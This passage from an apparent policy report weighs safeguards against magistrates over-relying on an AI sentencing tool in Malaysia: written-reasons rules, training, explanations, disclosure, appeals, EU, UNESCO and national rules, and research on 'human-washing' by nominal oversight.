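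Paying people to follow advice can also make them use it more, as it did in the experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues. A supervising judge who wants magistrates to check recommendations should therefore review a random sample of their sentences, including those that match the tool's recommendations, and ask how they checked.

### Written reasons

A court could require written reasons for departing from a recommendation, for following it, or for both. To see how each rule affects a magistrate's incentives, suppose again that either the recommendation or the magistrate's own sentence is correct, and let p be the probability that the magistrate's own is. A wrong sentence costs the magistrate c. Writing reasons costs d for departing and f for following. The magistrate departs if

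(1 − p)c + d < pc + f, which means p > 1/2 + (d − f) / 2c.

If writing reasons is 40% as costly to the magistrate as a mistake, the thresholds are:

| Reasons required for | How sure the magistrate must be before departing |
|---|---|
| Departing only | More than 70% |
| Following only | More than 30% |
| Both | More than 50% |
| Neither | More than 50% |

Requiring reasons only for departing from the tool's recommendation can make a magistrate who is 65% sure that the tool is wrong follow it anyway. If reasons are required only for following it, a magistrate may reject some recommendations that are probably right to avoid the paperwork. Requiring reasons for both removes the bias, and writing them may prompt a check that wouldn't happen if the court required no reasons.

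This seems the best of the three rules, but it takes the most time, and magistrates could satisfy it with stock phrases such as "Nine months reflects the seriousness of the offence", which would fit a six-month sentence equally well. A stricter version could require magistrates to name the strongest mitigating fact and say whether the tool had taken it into account. There seems to be no published experiment comparing these rules among judges, but a court could run one by assigning the rules to magistrates at random.

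### Training, explanations and uncertainty

Training could let new magistrates practise on old cases with some deliberately bad AI recommendations, then show them which ones they missed. Vicente and Matute cite studies in which people who saw an AI fail early on followed its advice less. Seeing an AI fail can also make people too reluctant to use good advice, so the exercise would need sound recommendations too. Training may also explain why the West Point cadets followed fewer wrong recommendations, but nobody has tested that.

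Malaysia has no mandatory or systematic AI training for its courts, according to the Blavatnik School of Government. The department that runs the country's Islamic courts reportedly has a training module on AI and ethics, but those courts are separate from the ones that use the sentencing tool.

One safeguard is to show the magistrate why the tool recommends nine months. Vicente and Matute report that some studies found explanations increased over-reliance, while others found they reduced it. They also cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues in which explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together.

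The results may be mixed because an explanation can sound convincing without helping anyone spot a mistake. "Offenders with this quantity of methamphetamine usually receive nine months" may be true, but it doesn't show that this defendant acted under threat. Links to the five most similar cases would be more useful, because the magistrate could see what had made earlier judges more lenient.

Displaying uncertainty might also help, if the display is clearer than the 52.56% in Moinol's case. A chart of past sentences would be easier to understand. Suppose 10 earlier offenders in one type of case all received nine months, while in another type five received three months and five received 15. The average is nine months in both, but the second chart would show the magistrate that almost nobody gets the average and that something important probably separates the offenders who got three months from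 those who got 15. It is unknown whether magistrates would then look for that difference.

A more radical approach is to show a recommendation only when it is likely to help. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, designed an algorithm to do this and tested it in a large experiment. It would be difficult to use in sentencing, because the software would need to predict when its advice would improve a sentence, and courts have no agreed measure of improvement. Magistrates could also misinterpret the absence of a recommendation, as Virginia's judges seem to have done.

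### Disclosure, appeals and reviews of many cases

Lawyers can catch some faults that a magistrate misses, and a court that studies many sentences together can catch others. There seems to be no direct test of these safeguards with a sentencing tool, but we can work out what each is in a position to detect:

| Fault | Early disclosure to the defence | Appeal | Review of many cases |
|---|---|---|---|
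| The magistrate enters the wrong drug weight | Likely to catch it | Could catch it if the record includes the inputs | Only by checking the inputs against the files |
| The tool leaves out a threat against the defendant | Likely, if the lawyer knows about the threat | Could catch it | Unlikely |
| The tool adds two months for unemployment | Only if lawyers can run the program | Unlikely | Likely |
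| Past sentences were too harsh | Unlikely | Could, if the High Court reconsiders the usual sentence | Only with an independent standard |
| A magistrate follows every recommendation | Unlikely | Unlikely | Likely |

Disclosure is the most useful of the three for an individual defendant, because it can prevent a wrong sentence instead of shortening one that has already begun. It has to include the inputs as well as the recommendation. The main risk is that the recommendation will anchor the lawyer too, so lawyers could decide what sentence to request before reading it.

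Appeals correct only the cases that reach the High Court. If 10 of 100 defendants with excessive sentences appeal and five succeed, the other 95 benefit only if the court explains its decisions and magistrates change their practice. The High Court gave no reasons for reducing Modili's sentence, so magistrates learned very little about when to depart from the tool.

### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act treats AI that helps judges apply the law to the facts of a case as high-risk. Under Article 14, the people who oversee such systems are meant to remain aware of automation bias. The warning experiments give reason to doubt that awareness will be enough. The EU has also delayed the high-risk rules, which will apply from December 2027 at the earliest, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

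The Act will require courts to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Banks (2026), in *Judges-in-the-loop*, concludes that the task is too big for the judges who use the tool to handle alone. A magistrate who sees one case at a time can't discover a consistent fault, such as the extra two months for unemployment. Vicente and Matute criticize current legislation for not defining adequate human supervision.

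UNESCO launched guidelines for AI in courts in December 2025. HackerNoon's *Courts Are Drowning in Cases* reports that the guidelines contain 15 principles and cover AI systems from development to use. As of July 2026, Malaysia had not formally adopted them.

Malaysia has no rules specifically on AI in criminal proceedings, according to the Blavatnik School. The Judges' Code of Ethics 2009 covers the High Court and the courts above it, and the Judicial Officers' Code of Ethics 2019 covers magistrates and Sessions Court judges. Both require independence and diligence. The Blavatnik School suggests that these duties could require judges and magistrates to form their own view of a case and verify AI output. A magistrate who follows every recommendation without checking it might therefore breach the code, but the code could be enforced only if someone noticed. The government published a consultation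 paper on a general AI bill in July 2026 and expected to introduce the bill by the end of the year.

The Malaysian Bar's Circular No. 242/2025 is stricter, but it concerns lawyers' own use of generative AI. Lawyers may use it for brainstorming, early drafts and formatting. They must not use it to verify case law or predict the outcome of a case, and must check everything it produces against authoritative sources. The circular doesn't help a lawyer contest a recommendation from the court's software. Lawyers in Sabah and Sarawak, where magistrates use that software, also have their own rules.

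Under judicial guidance from December 2023, judges in England and Wales should check the accuracy of anything an AI tool gives them. Buckland (2025), in *Future for AI, Machine Learning and Assistive Technology in the Justice System*, adds that the guidance describes AI as poor at supplying new information but more useful for confirming material the user would recognise as correct. This advice is sensible for a judge with 20 years' experience, but it protects a new magistrate less because they may not recognise the correct sentence.

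Norway's court administration has drafted guidance that would let judges use AI for tasks such as summarising facts, checking consistency and proofreading. The Norwegian Bar Association wants stricter limits. Gräsberg (2026), in *Norska advokatsamfundet om AI*, reports that the association warned of automation bias, because a well-written and apparently balanced AI draft could shape the judge's own analysis. The association opposes using AI to evaluate evidence, apply the law or write the court's reasons, and wants mandatory checks and a traceable record of use. It would allow AI to polish a text only after the judge had finished the legal work.

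This is another way of making judges decide first, which should prevent an AI draft from anchoring them. It wouldn't work for the Sabah tool without changing the tool's purpose, because the magistrate consults the recommendation to choose the sentence.

### Can human oversight justify a flawed tool?

All of these rules assume that a person will catch the software's mistakes. Green, who worked with Chen on the pretrial experiments described earlier, challenges that assumption in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). One example is the Loomis ruling, which relied on judges' freedom to override COMPAS. Green argues that if the tool is too unreliable to use without a judge's oversight, the case for using it depends on evidence that such oversight works, and the court had very little. Requiring oversight eased the court's concerns about errors and bias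 without reducing the harm.

Green's argument applies especially to novices, because nobody has published a test of whether new magistrates can tell the Sabah tool's good recommendations from its bad ones.

Judges are inconsistent without the tool, so a tool that makes errors could still improve their decisions if their unaided errors were larger. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite research on six pretrial instruments that scored between 64% and 73% on a measure where a coin toss would score 50%. Virginia's tool scored 58% on the same measure. The six instruments provide useful information but are far from reliable.

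But the reply also needs evidence. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi say that comparisons between algorithms and human judges have had mixed results, and a tool with only modest effects on judges' decisions can't remove much of their inconsistency. If the tool influences magistrates enough to make sentences consistent, its mistakes will matter too. The best answer to Green would be a trial showing that magistrates, including beginners, make fewer serious mistakes with the tool than without it.

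Lord Sales, deputy president of the UK Supreme Court, warned that as AI becomes more reliable, people will be more inclined to accept its answers, and the human overseer could gradually become a rubber stamp (reported in the Bulgarian article *AI искове, AI съдия*). A magistrate also gets far less practice at spotting bad recommendations when they make up one in 500 rather than one in 10.

The public may not notice if oversight becomes a formality. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which a total of 7,651 people rated the fairness of sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. Each decision came from a human, an algorithm or a human who had reviewed an algorithm's recommendation. Participants rated the algorithm alone as less fair than the human alone. Adding a human reviewer closed this gap, even when the reviewer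 barely examined the case. The gap closed completely among white and conservative participants, but only partly among Black liberals.

NJB's *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*, an earlier account of the research, reports that the researchers varied whether the judge's review was thorough or brief, and that a brief one was enough. Chen and colleagues call the danger "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a flawed process look legitimate. Written reasons could add to this danger if they were only stock phrases, since a 2026 paper by Henning and Langenbach, listed by Erasmus University Rotterdam, reports that giving reasons makes public decisions seem fairer.

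These findings concern how people perceive decisions, so they can't show that a review was real or improved the sentence. They do suggest that a court shouldn't take a lack of complaints as evidence that its safeguards work. A defendant who sees a magistrate pause, look at the screen and announce a nine-month sentence may feel fairly treated, but can't know whether the magistrate considered any other sentence.
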